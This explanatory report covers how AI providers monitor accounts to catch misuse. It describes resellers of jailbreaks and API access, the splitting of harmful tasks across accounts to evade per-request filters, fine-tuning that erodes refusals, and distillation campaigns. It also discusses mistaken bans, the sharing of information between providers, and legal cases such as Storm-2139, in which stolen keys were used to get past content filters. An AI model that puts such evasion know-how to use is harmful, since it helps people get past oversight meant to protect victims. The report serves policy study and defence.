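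Filters that judge one answer at a time have the same weakness as data screening, so monitoring patterns of use matters here too. Fine-tuned models usually have a narrow purpose, which should make misuse easier to spot. For example, requests for malware would stand out on an account whose model was supposedly trained to sort invoices.

### A medical assistant trained on innocent data

Suppose a company that runs a telephone health service fine-tunes a hosted model on 5,000 replies from its nurses, with patients' names removed. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists medical diagnosis as a possible use for reinforcement fine-tuning, and nothing in the company's data is harmful. The tuned model is better at medicine, but it also answers some dangerous requests that the original would have refused. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can have this effect, according to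 a Stanford HAI summary of their work. The company may not notice because it tests the model only on medical questions.

Screening the data would not reveal the problem, and it might reject the file for the wrong reason, since replies to suicidal callers necessarily mention self-harm. Testing the finished model is more likely to find the weakness, and the names of the failed categories would help the company fix it. The company could add examples of proper refusals and retrain, but *Safety at One Shot* (2026) notes that mixing safety examples into training can require large, carefully prepared datasets and a lot of computing power. That paper proposes patching the tuned model with a single example instead.

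An auditing agent might give this assistant a high score, and it is debatable whether that would be a false alarm. Egler and colleagues counted alarms on benign jobs as mistakes, but admitted that some of those alarms were reasonable. Their Kashmiri model, for instance, occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very usefully. The experiment's false-alarm rate therefore measures how often the agent flagged jobs with no bad intent, including some that had weakened the model's safeguards.

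The provider should block the assistant until the company repairs it, because a caller looking for dangerous help could exploit the weakness whatever the company intended. If the caller couldn't have got that help alone, the company would have unknowingly given them a new capability. But the provider has no reason to close the company's account without evidence of bad intent, such as the company trying to hide the weakness after learning about it.

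## Monitoring accounts after access is granted

A provider vets customers and tests their fine-tuned models before it knows what the customers will do. If a customer means harm, the evidence usually appears later, in how they use the account.

In 2026, Anthropic investigated an account used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Anthropic's filters didn't block the work because the research was dual-use and focused on weakening a virus. But the rest of the account's activity showed that it belonged to a reseller, since it had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days on behalf of more than a dozen unrelated customers. The operator also signed in through the same proxies (servers that hide where a connection comes from) as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

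A filter that judges one request at a time could have checked only the grant application. Anthropic could identify the reseller by looking at the account over several days and connect the reseller to the banned group by comparing accounts. Comparing accounts matters most when a seller keeps each account small enough to look ordinary.

Filters that judge each request separately also miss harmful work that someone has divided up. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) warns that users can easily get around some filters by splitting a task into harmless-looking parts or spreading it across accounts. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who spread a project across a series of short-lived accounts. No single account contained the whole project, but OpenAI linked the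 accounts and banned them.

### Why a seller is easier to see than a buyer

Suppose a filter flags one in 20 harmful requests, because most harmful requests look innocent, and one in 1,000 harmless requests. We can use these invented rates to see what changes when buyers share an account.

| Account | Requests in a month | Flags to expect |
|---|---|---|
| An honest heavy user | 1,000 harmless | 1 |
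| A criminal using their own account | 20 harmful | 1 |
| A seller with 30 such criminals on one account | 600 harmful | 30 |

The provider can't tell the lone criminal from the honest user, but the seller stands out. If the seller gave each buyer a separate account, each account would again have about one flag, and the provider would have to notice that the 30 accounts were linked.

Providers say they look for unusual volume, repetitive requests, coordinated timing, shared payment methods and overlapping network addresses. The Frontier Model Forum also mentions sign-ins from unexpected places. None of these signals is strong evidence on its own, since everyone in an office may share a network address, and an honest company's chatbot may serve thousands of strangers through one account.

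Vetting makes monitoring signals easier to interpret because the provider knows what the customer said the account was for. Anthropic can remove a member of its Cyber Verification Program for serving clients without approval, so it doesn't have to show that the clients meant harm.

Sellers of finished work are harder to spot in this way, because their buyers never send requests to the provider. The account looks like one busy person's, so the provider has to look for clues in the work itself. Anthropic removed an account that had written or rewritten political articles for about 70 fabricated news sites, and traced it to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some slanted the same news story in opposite directions for different audiences, which would be odd for a campaigner but makes sense for a firm that writes for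 any paying client.

Anthropic banned accounts linked to the ShinyHunters collective. One of the banned users, a French speaker and suspected affiliate, used Claude to help develop a shop that sold stolen payment-card records through Telegram. The records came with the victims' personal details and a map of their addresses. A related service let people search stolen French databases.

Buyers didn't need Claude to use either service, so both could keep running after the ban. The operator had also continued building the shop using an API key stolen from an Anthropic customer. When a key is stolen, the provider has to warn its owner, who would otherwise appear responsible.

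Automatic signals usually need human investigators to interpret them. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and said it had found them through automated safeguards and work by its threat intelligence team.

### How Anthropic found three campaigns to copy Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Companies often legitimately distill their own models.

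| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

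The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a programmer using an AI agent could easily reach. Many of the prompts were also unremarkable. Anthropic's example was a request for careful data analysis, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms and confirmed Anthropic's findings.

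The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its model, and it used the disclosure to argue for export controls. But the details are specific, and the companies would be well placed to dispute them.

Copying a model is a different harm from selling criminals a way past its safeguards. According to Anthropic, the companies wanted Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and using software tools for their own products. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which could lead to misuse. That is a prediction about what other people would do with the copies.

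The case is still good evidence about detection, because these companies reached Claude through the same kind of reseller that serves ordinary customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Kriminal's operators have far fewer customers and could hide their requests in similar traffic, though they would produce fewer of the patterns that exposed the AI companies.

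The copying continued after the bans. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, over nine times February's total. When it closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the whole operation, instead of banning accounts one by one. It can also demand identity checks from accounts that show signs of resale, although rented identities make these checks less effective.

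Providers also have to decide when to ban accounts. Banning the first one they find may alert the operator before they have found the rest, but waiting allows more harm. In an earlier espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, but banned accounts as it identified them and told the affected organisations. That seems right when victims can protect themselves if warned. A provider investigating a company that is copying its model has a better reason to wait.

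### Stored records and the privacy objection

A provider can't compare this week's requests with last week's if it has deleted the earlier ones. Anthropic therefore introduced 30-day retention for its most capable models alongside Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic, this affected organisations that had zero data retention. Consumer plans didn't change because the company already kept their requests and answers.

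Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety filters under zero data retention agreements, so it could count an account's flags as in the invented example. But without the requests, staff can't check later whether the flags were right.

Because verified users face fewer blocks, the Cyber Verification Program also requires data retention, and by default Anthropic's staff must be able to review what the automated systems flag. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally with zero data retention, but a company that uses this access to build a security product for customers can't.

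Many honest customers can't easily accept these terms. Banks, law firms and drug companies have rules about who may see confidential material, and a provider that keeps their requests becomes another company they must audit and disclose to clients. Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes the company's warning of "real risks to our business success" if competitors didn't do the same.

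Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it opened as a public beta on 23 November 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed the system with more than 100 customers. Customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, for the same 30 days. According to Metz, the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which scans the records at intervals for signs of serious misuse. If the software finds something, the customer gets an alert with details and decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't see the data behind it.

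This works well when the customer is the victim. Someone using a bank's stolen API key may send requests that look ordinary one at a time, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The bank's security team has every reason to investigate an alert.

It works much less well when the customer is the one reselling access, because the alert goes to the people Anthropic is trying to catch, and Anthropic can't read the records to check their explanation. Anthropic could still restrict the account based on the alert alone, but with a greater risk of punishing an honest customer. Limiting the system to eligible organisations makes reselling less likely, since a bank is unlikely to do it, but the risk would grow if Anthropic offered the system to small firms it knows less about.

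The system covers requests through Anthropic's main API but does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear from Anthropic's announcement whether the scans can compare one customer's records with another's, which might be necessary to find a seller's linked accounts.

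OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that automated systems look for patterns across related requests, while its staff receive only the type and severity of a problem. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share their records.

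OpenAI said it could detect patterns without anyone at the company reading the content. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* observed that outsiders could not check this claim at the time because the company had not published the technical details.

### Mistaken bans

False alarms fall unevenly on honest customers, although the invented example assumed otherwise. A researcher who reverse-engineers software may set off the filter in one request out of 20, and would then get 30 flags from 600 requests, as many as the seller. Looking at accounts over time makes sellers easier to find, but it also concentrates false alarms on people with unusual, legitimate jobs.

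On 23 October 2026, OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher known as log4j. About two days earlier, the researcher had begun posting about gaining full control of their own 2025 Samsung television, whose well-targeted advertisements had made them suspicious. They said the television sent data to Samsung and about 400 partners, which nobody had independently verified. According to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan" chỉ vì làm việc này* (2026), OpenAI's email accused them of "Cyber Abuse" and included an appeal button, but didn't say what they had done.

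The researcher said they had lost about $500 and had never used OpenAI's tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities, only to reverse-engineer software on their own machine. Both defenders and attackers use reverse engineering, which means taking finished software apart to work out how it operates. It isn't clear that the television work caused the ban. The post announcing the ban didn't mention the television, and according to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, OpenAI had not said what it flagged as of 28 October.

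OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni responded publicly to the wider complaints. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that he said nobody should lose an account simply for reverse-engineering a device. He called the blocks largely accidental and said the company was fixing them. He came close to admitting that OpenAI's controls were catching the wrong people, but his response doesn't settle log4j's case.

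A label such as "Cyber Abuse" gives an honest customer almost nothing to respond to. They don't know whether to explain a project, report a stolen password or apologise for breaking a rule they hadn't understood. OpenAI could have named the day or the project that caused concern. The best argument against explaining more is that a criminal could use the details to avoid detection next time, but naming the day or the project wouldn't have revealed how OpenAI found the problem. That seems a reasonable minimum for a customer who has used the service for months and paid for it, except when an explanation would warn the target of a police investigation.

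Appeals also need someone to consider them properly. One user said they received a form letter rejecting their appeal in less than an hour, while another said OpenAI restored their account about 20 minutes after they had appealed several times. CafeF could not verify these stories, and OpenAI has not published figures on similar bans. If both are accurate, the outcome may depend partly on persistence, which does not show that a user is innocent. Kiến Thức found no standard deadline for handling appeals at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

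In April 2026, Anthropic also suspended Peter Steinberger, the founder of the AI agent platform OpenClaw, over "suspicious signals" that it said indicated a policy violation, then reversed the decision within hours. Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours* reports that Steinberger thought he was banned for trying to make a Claude feature work with OpenClaw. Anthropic didn't give a specific reason. Steinberger had a large audience on X, and a less prominent customer might have waited much longer for a reversal.

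Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw Cyber Verification Program access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. If it withdraws access by mistake, a testing firm that has built its business around that access could be unable to finish a client's work. The provider should be able to suspend dangerous access at once, but a prompt review by someone who had no part in the decision would limit the damage from mistakes. Restoring an account does not change a tester's legal exposure, which depends on contracts and law.

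Mistaken bans can also make monitoring less useful by pushing people to run models themselves, where no provider can monitor them. Matt Brown, a security consultant who had faced similar restrictions, said they encouraged him to invest in his own hardware and alternative models. His work was harmless: he used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a monitor on his propane tank.

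### Sharing information between providers

If one provider bans a seller, the seller can open an account with another. Some sellers, like Kriminal, don't need to, because they already use several companies' models. Each company therefore sees only part of their business.

Anthropic found the same problem with a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio used Claude to operate over 4,700 fake personalities, which talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. It used other companies' models to suggest replies for human workers and to produce profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing game, and Anthropic says the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. Anthropic banned the accounts and gave its findings to the other AI companies, which could then look for the studio among their own customers.

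Shared information would also help when an operation moves to the provider with the weakest safeguards. Anthropic saw employees of the Chinese company Zhipu give up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities, then switch to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they thought those were less protected.

The companies already share some technical evidence. After the February disclosure, Anthropic said it was sharing indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum encourages developers to share threat information voluntarily, but warns that too much detail could help attackers.

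Sharing a list of banned people would go further than sharing network addresses or patterns of use. It would catch a seller who signs up elsewhere under the same name, but not one who rents a new identity or uses an open-weight model. The list could also include the wrong person, such as one of the Indonesians who rent out their identities.

A shared list would also make mistaken bans much worse. Today, a researcher banned by OpenAI can take the work to Anthropic or Google. If those companies automatically honoured each other's bans, one unexplained decision could shut the researcher out of every leading hosted model, and an appeal to the first company might not correct the others' records. Companies also ban people under rules that have little to do with crime and that a rival has no reason to enforce. Anthropic excludes users in certain countries, and shortly before Steinberger's suspension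 it had banned third-party agent platforms like his from using Claude, citing the strain on its infrastructure.

Providers could get most of the benefit of a common blacklist by checking their own records when another company warns them about a customer, and banning the customer only if those records also show misuse. The warning should state the reason for the original ban, and the company that sent it should tell every recipient if it later reverses the decision. Customers should be able to learn of a warning and challenge it, unless that would endanger an investigation. This would be slower than a common blacklist and some sellers would get through, but an honest specialist would be much less likely to lose access at several providers because of one false alarm.

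## Contracts, lawsuits and laws against passing the capability on

A banned seller still has the skill, the customers and the money from past sales. The provider can also enforce its contract or sue, and a government can prosecute. How well these measures work depends on what the seller passed on and how they got it. Someone who resells a stolen API key has probably broken several laws, but it is much less clear which law stops someone from selling a jailbreak they worked out on their own paid account.

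### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI lets Daybreak customers use the programme only for their own security work. They may not resell it, route other people's requests through their account or build it into a product for customers. A company that wants to serve clients has to apply separately to become a partner. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, some partners build the models into their own security products, which give customers limited results. Others sell a service in which their trained staff stay "hands-on-keyboard" and the customer receives the outcome. Direct access to the model stays with the partners, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*.

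Anthropic also separates a customer's own work from work for others. If the independent bug hunter finds a flaw in a retailer's website and reports it through the retailer's public bounty programme, Anthropic counts this as internal use, which her approval covers. If the retailer then hires her to look for more flaws, she is working for a client and needs separate approval, although the website and her methods haven't changed. This makes some sense, because a client chooses the target and receives the results privately, and a criminal client would want both.

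Firms can also ask Anthropic to approve a "constrained product", which customers use without directing the model or seeing its raw output. For now, Anthropic approves these only for defensive work with data retention switched on. It doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers write their own prompts, so a firm can't get approval through the programme for a service like Kriminal's, however carefully it checks its customers.

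| Form of transfer | What the terms do | Who escapes them |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | General rules often ban jailbreaking, but the two programmes' terms don't single out describing a technique to someone else | A specialist who sells the description and never touches the buyer's account |
| Access | OpenAI bans resale and proxying; Anthropic bans serving customers without approval | Sellers who use stolen accounts and never agreed to anything |
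| Altered model | Customers of a hosted model don't normally receive its parameters, and letting strangers use a tuned copy is a form of access | Anyone who alters an open-weight model, since neither programme's terms apply |
| Hired labour | OpenAI requires a partnership and Anthropic requires approval of each service | An approved firm whose client has lied about who they are |

Under Anthropic's managed-service terms, clients receive only finished work that staff have reviewed. This restricts access to the model, but it does less to protect the victims of a client who lied, because the finished work could still be a working exploit.

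The penalties are modest. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves customers without approval, while OpenAI's guide to Daybreak names no specific penalty for reselling. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a court filing, describes the company's procedure for the OpenAI models it hosts. Microsoft emails the customer and usually lets them explain or fix the problem. It can suspend or end access if they don't, or immediately if the abuse is severe or keeps happening. None of these penalties recovers what a seller has earned. A provider could sue the seller for breach of contract, but it would have to find them first, and the buyers never signed a contract with the provider.

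Microsoft's customer agreement makes customers responsible for what their users do. If an employee of an honest company secretly rents out its access, Microsoft can hold the company to the contract without proving that the managers knew. This gives companies a reason to monitor their own staff, which Microsoft can't do for them.

### Storm-2139

Microsoft has taken the best-documented legal action against people who sold a way past AI safeguards. In late July 2024 it discovered that someone was using API keys stolen from its customers to make prohibited images with DALL·E, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft offered through its cloud. Microsoft alleges that a group used the keys and purpose-built software to make thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

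Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides its members into creators, providers and users. Creators developed the tools. Providers modified and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price, and gave buyers detailed instructions along with access. Users made the images.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records that the judge allowed Microsoft to seize a website the company considered essential to the operation. When the court made the case public in January 2025, people on the group's message boards began guessing who the unnamed defendants were. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame someone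 else. One of them claimed that a rival's service had more than 3,500 users, but the figure isn't reliable because the sender was trying to shift blame.

On 27 February 2025, Microsoft named four people: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It called all four developers, but its own chart of the network lists only Yuen as a creator and the other three as providers. It had also identified one person in Illinois and another in Florida, but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the Illinois defendant but kept the right to bring them again.

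The other defendants are an alleged provider in Austria and seven alleged users. Microsoft accuses four of the users of making harmful images. The other three got in without permission but don't seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Is Yuen accused? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering Microsoft's computers without authorisation and causing it losses | No |
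| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, circumvention | Getting past the controls on access to Microsoft's copyrighted software | No |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, trafficking | Making or supplying tools designed to get past those controls | Yes |
| Lanham Act (trademark law) | Spreading harmful images whose hidden data named Microsoft as their source | No |
| Racketeering law | Running a criminal enterprise through fraud | Yes |
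| Trespass | Interfering with Microsoft's computers | No |
| Interference with contracts | Using up credit that Microsoft's customers had paid for | No |

Microsoft's claims against Yuen show how a company can sue a toolmaker. Microsoft says he adapted the group's software to work with Google's cloud, apparently using stolen Google credentials. It doesn't accuse him of entering Microsoft's own computers, so it doesn't name him in the claims that depend on entry.

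For each of the two copyright claims, Microsoft asks for either its actual losses or $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations. At that minimum number of violations, the second option comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim. Microsoft could also receive three times its losses under the racketeering law. Collecting from people in Iran or Vietnam would be difficult, so the seizure and the publicity were probably worth more to Microsoft than the damages.

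These are still only allegations. In *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline of such operations, Microsoft reports seizing the network's domains and cutting off its revenue but mentions no judgment, arrest or criminal charge in this case. The timeline does list arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for sellers of phishing kits, so the omission is probably not an oversight. In early 2025 Microsoft was preparing referrals to police in several countries, and an investigation may still be going on.

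Microsoft thought the case had a strong deterrent effect, based on how the group's members reacted. Their reaction is good evidence that the case frightened them, but not that it deterred others. Criminals were still stealing API keys from Anthropic's customers in 2026, and Kriminal was openly selling subscriptions that summer. Besides suing, Microsoft replaced the stolen keys, and it says the abuse would otherwise have continued past September 2024.

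Suing a seller is easier in one respect if the seller opened the accounts, because the provider can claim breach of contract. In Storm-2139, Microsoft could only argue that the defendants had interfered with other people's contracts. In May 2026, a New York court let Microsoft seize the infrastructure of a group that sold fraudulently obtained software certificates, which make a program look trustworthy. According to the law blog internetcases, the group had used shell companies and forged identity documents to open more than 580 accounts itself, and Microsoft's claims included breach of contract. The court noted that Microsoft had already revoked more than 200 certificates without stopping the group. The case did not involve AI, but a reseller who buys accounts through rented identities works in much the same way.

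### Selling skill without stolen access

Most of Microsoft's claims would fail against a specialist who pays for an ordinary subscription, finds a jailbreak and sells the text for $50, because the specialist hasn't stolen a key or used up another customer's credit. The specialist has probably broken the provider's rules, but in the United States that isn't enough for a hacking charge. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police sergeant who had looked up a number plate for money in a database he was allowed to use. It held that misusing permitted access doesn't break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. A provider could argue that a filter makes some of the model's answers off limits, but the analogy with a locked file is weak, since the answer doesn't exist until the model writes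 it.

The copyright claim about trafficking in tools looks more promising for a provider because it doesn't require the seller to have entered any system. But the tool must get past a control on access to a copyrighted work. Microsoft argues that its filtering software is such a work and that the defendants reached parts of its systems they would otherwise have been denied. A court might accept this argument for purpose-built software but doubt that a paragraph of text is a tool, or that a chatbot's refusal protects anybody's copyright.

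American law mostly holds sellers liable for their part in a buyer's crime. Prosecutors can charge someone who deliberately helps with a crime or agrees to take part in one. These charges usually cover a specialist hired to write malware for a gang. Deliberate help or agreement is harder to prove against someone who sells the same malware to 500 strangers and asks no questions.

Britain has laws that fit sellers better. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to supply an "article", which can be a program or just electronic data, believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. The Fraud Act 2006 has a similar offence for articles designed for fraud, with a maximum sentence of ten years. A file containing a jailbreak could plausibly count as an article under either law, and advertising it on a criminal forum would make the seller's belief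 much easier to prove to a jury. An honest trainer who sells the same file to banks' security teams would have a good defence.

### Britain's ban on AI tools for child abuse images

The United Kingdom has gone further with models altered to create child sexual abuse images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a thing for creating such images. The maximum sentence is five years, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

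The offence may not be in force. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, said in May that the Act would take effect on 29 June. But in late August the official text of the section, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, was still labelled "Prospective", meaning it had not yet taken effect. Different parts of an Act can take effect on different dates, so the official label is the better guide to this offence.

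Once the law applies, prosecutors won't have to show that the buyer made a picture or that the seller helped with any particular crime. A specialist who fine-tunes an image model for this purpose commits an offence by adapting it, even if nobody buys the result, and a buyer commits an offence by possessing it. Nobody can recall the altered model, but every copy remains illegal anywhere in the country.

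The difficult cases concern purpose. A general image model that could be made to produce abuse images was not obviously made or adapted for that. Suppose someone removes all the refusals from such a model to make adult pornography, posts it online and learns that some users are making images of children. The charge would be weak for that version, because the person adapted it for something else. If they kept improving the model in response to those users' requests, a prosecutor would have evidence that they adapted the later versions to produce abuse images.

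The ban could also apply to people who need to test whether a model can produce such images. In November 2025, the government proposed letting authorised testers, including AI developers and child-protection charities, run these tests lawfully.

A similar ban on possessing models that help with exploits would do much more damage. Almost nobody has a legitimate use for a model made to produce child abuse images, but thousands of honest companies need software that breaks into computers. The ban would criminalize the penetration testers whom Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to equip.

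British law also applies to people who order intimate images from others. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask somebody else to create one, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026). Under this law, the forum seller who offered fake nude images of any woman for $1 would have committed an offence in Britain with each order, and so would the customers. The 2026 Act also bans "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, as UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports.

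### Export rules and the two hacking precedents

Export law is unusual because it has long covered help as well as goods. The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which control military technology, require a licence to provide foreigners with a "defense service". This includes assistance and training, even if no equipment is supplied.

In September 2021, the US Justice Department used these rules in a settlement with Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, three former members of the American intelligence services or military. Between 2016 and 2019, they were senior managers at a company in the United Arab Emirates that hacked computers and phones for the country's government. They had previously worked for an American company with a licence for such services, which had repeatedly told its staff that they would need a new licence to work for the Emirati firm, but the three joined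 without one.

Prosecutors charged the men with conspiring to break the arms-export rules and to commit computer crimes. They deferred the charges in return for the men agreeing to pay a combined $1.685 million, give up their security clearances for life and accept limits on future work. The men had mostly supplied support, direction and supervision for other people's hacking systems, so the case is the closest precedent for punishing people who sell their skills.

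But the rules applied because the hacking systems counted as military technology, the men were American and the customer was foreign. Fine-tuning a commercial chatbot wouldn't normally meet the first condition, and a specialist in Moscow selling to a neighbour would meet none of them. The government also knew who the three men were and could threaten their careers and clearances. The people who run Kriminal have taken care to avoid being exposed to such threats.

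Peter Williams received a harsher punishment in a more recent case. Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the defence company L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Over about three years he took at least eight components of these tools and sold them to a Russian broker, which openly advertised to customers including the Russian government. Under his contracts, the broker would pay him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and more for follow-on support. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

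Williams's crime was stealing trade secrets from his employer. If he had discovered the flaws at home and written the tools himself, prosecutors would have needed another charge. The case is therefore a good guide to what might happen to an employee of an AI company or an approved testing firm who sold a jailbreak learned at work, but it is much less useful for predicting what would happen to an independent specialist, who owns what they have discovered.

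Stolen exploits, jailbreaks and altered open-weight models also differ in how long they stay useful. After a software company fixes a flaw, each customer still has to install the fix, so an exploit can work for years against those who haven't. A provider can block a jailbreak of a hosted model for everyone at once, but nobody can fix the copies of an altered open-weight model. Courts that punish sellers according to the harm they caused would have to distinguish between these products, even if one specialist sold all three.

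An American needs a licence for any contract, service or job that they know may help with certain foreign purposes, including chemical and biological weapons, and military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China. This requirement doesn't depend on a list of military technology. It would cover someone who fine-tuned a biology model for a foreign weapons programme, even if the model was free to download. The European Union's dual-use rules also treat advice and training as technical assistance, but they apply to help with listed technology and mainly concern weapons and military uses.

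These rules suit a specialist with one dangerous foreign client better than the ordinary criminal market, where the seller often doesn't know the buyer's country. American export law also generally exempts published information, so a person who posts a jailbreak free for everyone may face less legal risk than one who sends it privately to a single foreign customer. This is the reverse of what would limit misuse, but the exemption protects ordinary science, and narrowing it for jailbreaks would be hard to do without also affecting researchers who publish their findings.

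### What protects honest testers

A company that runs a bug bounty gives testers permission in advance by publishing what they may test and how to report their findings. But it can only give permission for its own systems. If a tester of Fable 5 attacks a stranger's server with a method the model produced, the tester's arrangement with Anthropic is no defence.

Testers outside such a programme rely on a mix of partial protections. In May 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, meaning testing that aims to avoid harm and uses the results mainly to improve security. This policy was an improvement, but a later administration can change it, and it doesn't stop a company from suing.

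*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and disclose problems responsibly, and not to close those people's accounts for doing so. It proposes that independent reviewers, such as universities, could help decide who qualifies. The promise not to close accounts may matter more in practice, because few AI companies have taken researchers to court but many people have lost accounts, including the researcher known as log4j.

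In January 2026, the bounty platform HackerOne published a standard commitment for companies to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not take legal action over it. It binds only companies that adopt it. The protection also has to apply to a particular piece of work rather than to a person, since the extortionist linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected legitimate bounties. Someone who reports one flaw honestly and sells the next should be protected only for the first.

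Researchers have had less success with copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans getting past controls on access to copyrighted works, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. One already covers good-faith research into security flaws. In the 2024 round, supporters of AI research asked for another to clearly cover testing generative models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian refused in October, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office accepted that the research was important, but thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own services, including account suspensions, which an exemption would not have reversed.

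That reasoning was sensible, but it left a gap. Four months later, Microsoft alleged in its amended complaint that the Storm-2139 defendants had broken the same ban partly by getting round its content filters. If a court accepted that argument, it could also apply to a researcher who got round the filters honestly, using a paid account. Microsoft has shown no sign of wanting to sue such researchers, and its case is very different because it involves stolen keys. Still, a researcher without much money might reasonably prefer a written exemption to trusting Microsoft not to sue.

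A written safe harbour can be useful without being generous. It could require testers to use their own accounts, stop once they have shown the problem, tell the provider before anyone else and avoid other people's data. Honest testers can meet these conditions fairly easily, but sellers can't tell the provider first without ruining the product they sell.

### Teaching and assisting

Even with a safe harbour, someone has to decide when explaining a technique becomes helping with a crime. People learn these skills from lectures, papers and conversations as well as from sellers, and most of those who teach how models fail want the models to be better defended.

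American law on explosives offers a usable test. It is a crime to teach someone to make a bomb if the teacher intends the lesson to be used in a violent federal crime, or knows that the particular person being taught intends to use it that way. A chemistry lecturer who explains an explosive reaction to 200 students without that intent does not break this law, even if one of the students, unknown to the lecturer, plans to use it in such a crime.

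Applied to jailbreaking, this would protect a university course that explains why refusals fail and uses examples that providers have already blocked. It would also protect a published paper, though the author should tell the affected companies beforehand. It would not protect a tutor who carries on with the lesson after a student mentions that he wants to empty pensioners' bank accounts. Payment isn't decisive, because the university charges fees too and the tutor would be just as guilty if he taught for free.

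Sanctions law is stricter. Virgil Griffith, an American who worked on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, spoke at a conference in North Korea in 2019 after the State Department refused him permission to go. Prosecutors said his talk covered how the country could use cryptocurrency to launder money and evade sanctions. His lawyers argued that the information was already public. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to break the sanctions, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison. The same talk would have been legal in Chicago, because its content mattered less than his knowing who was in the audience.

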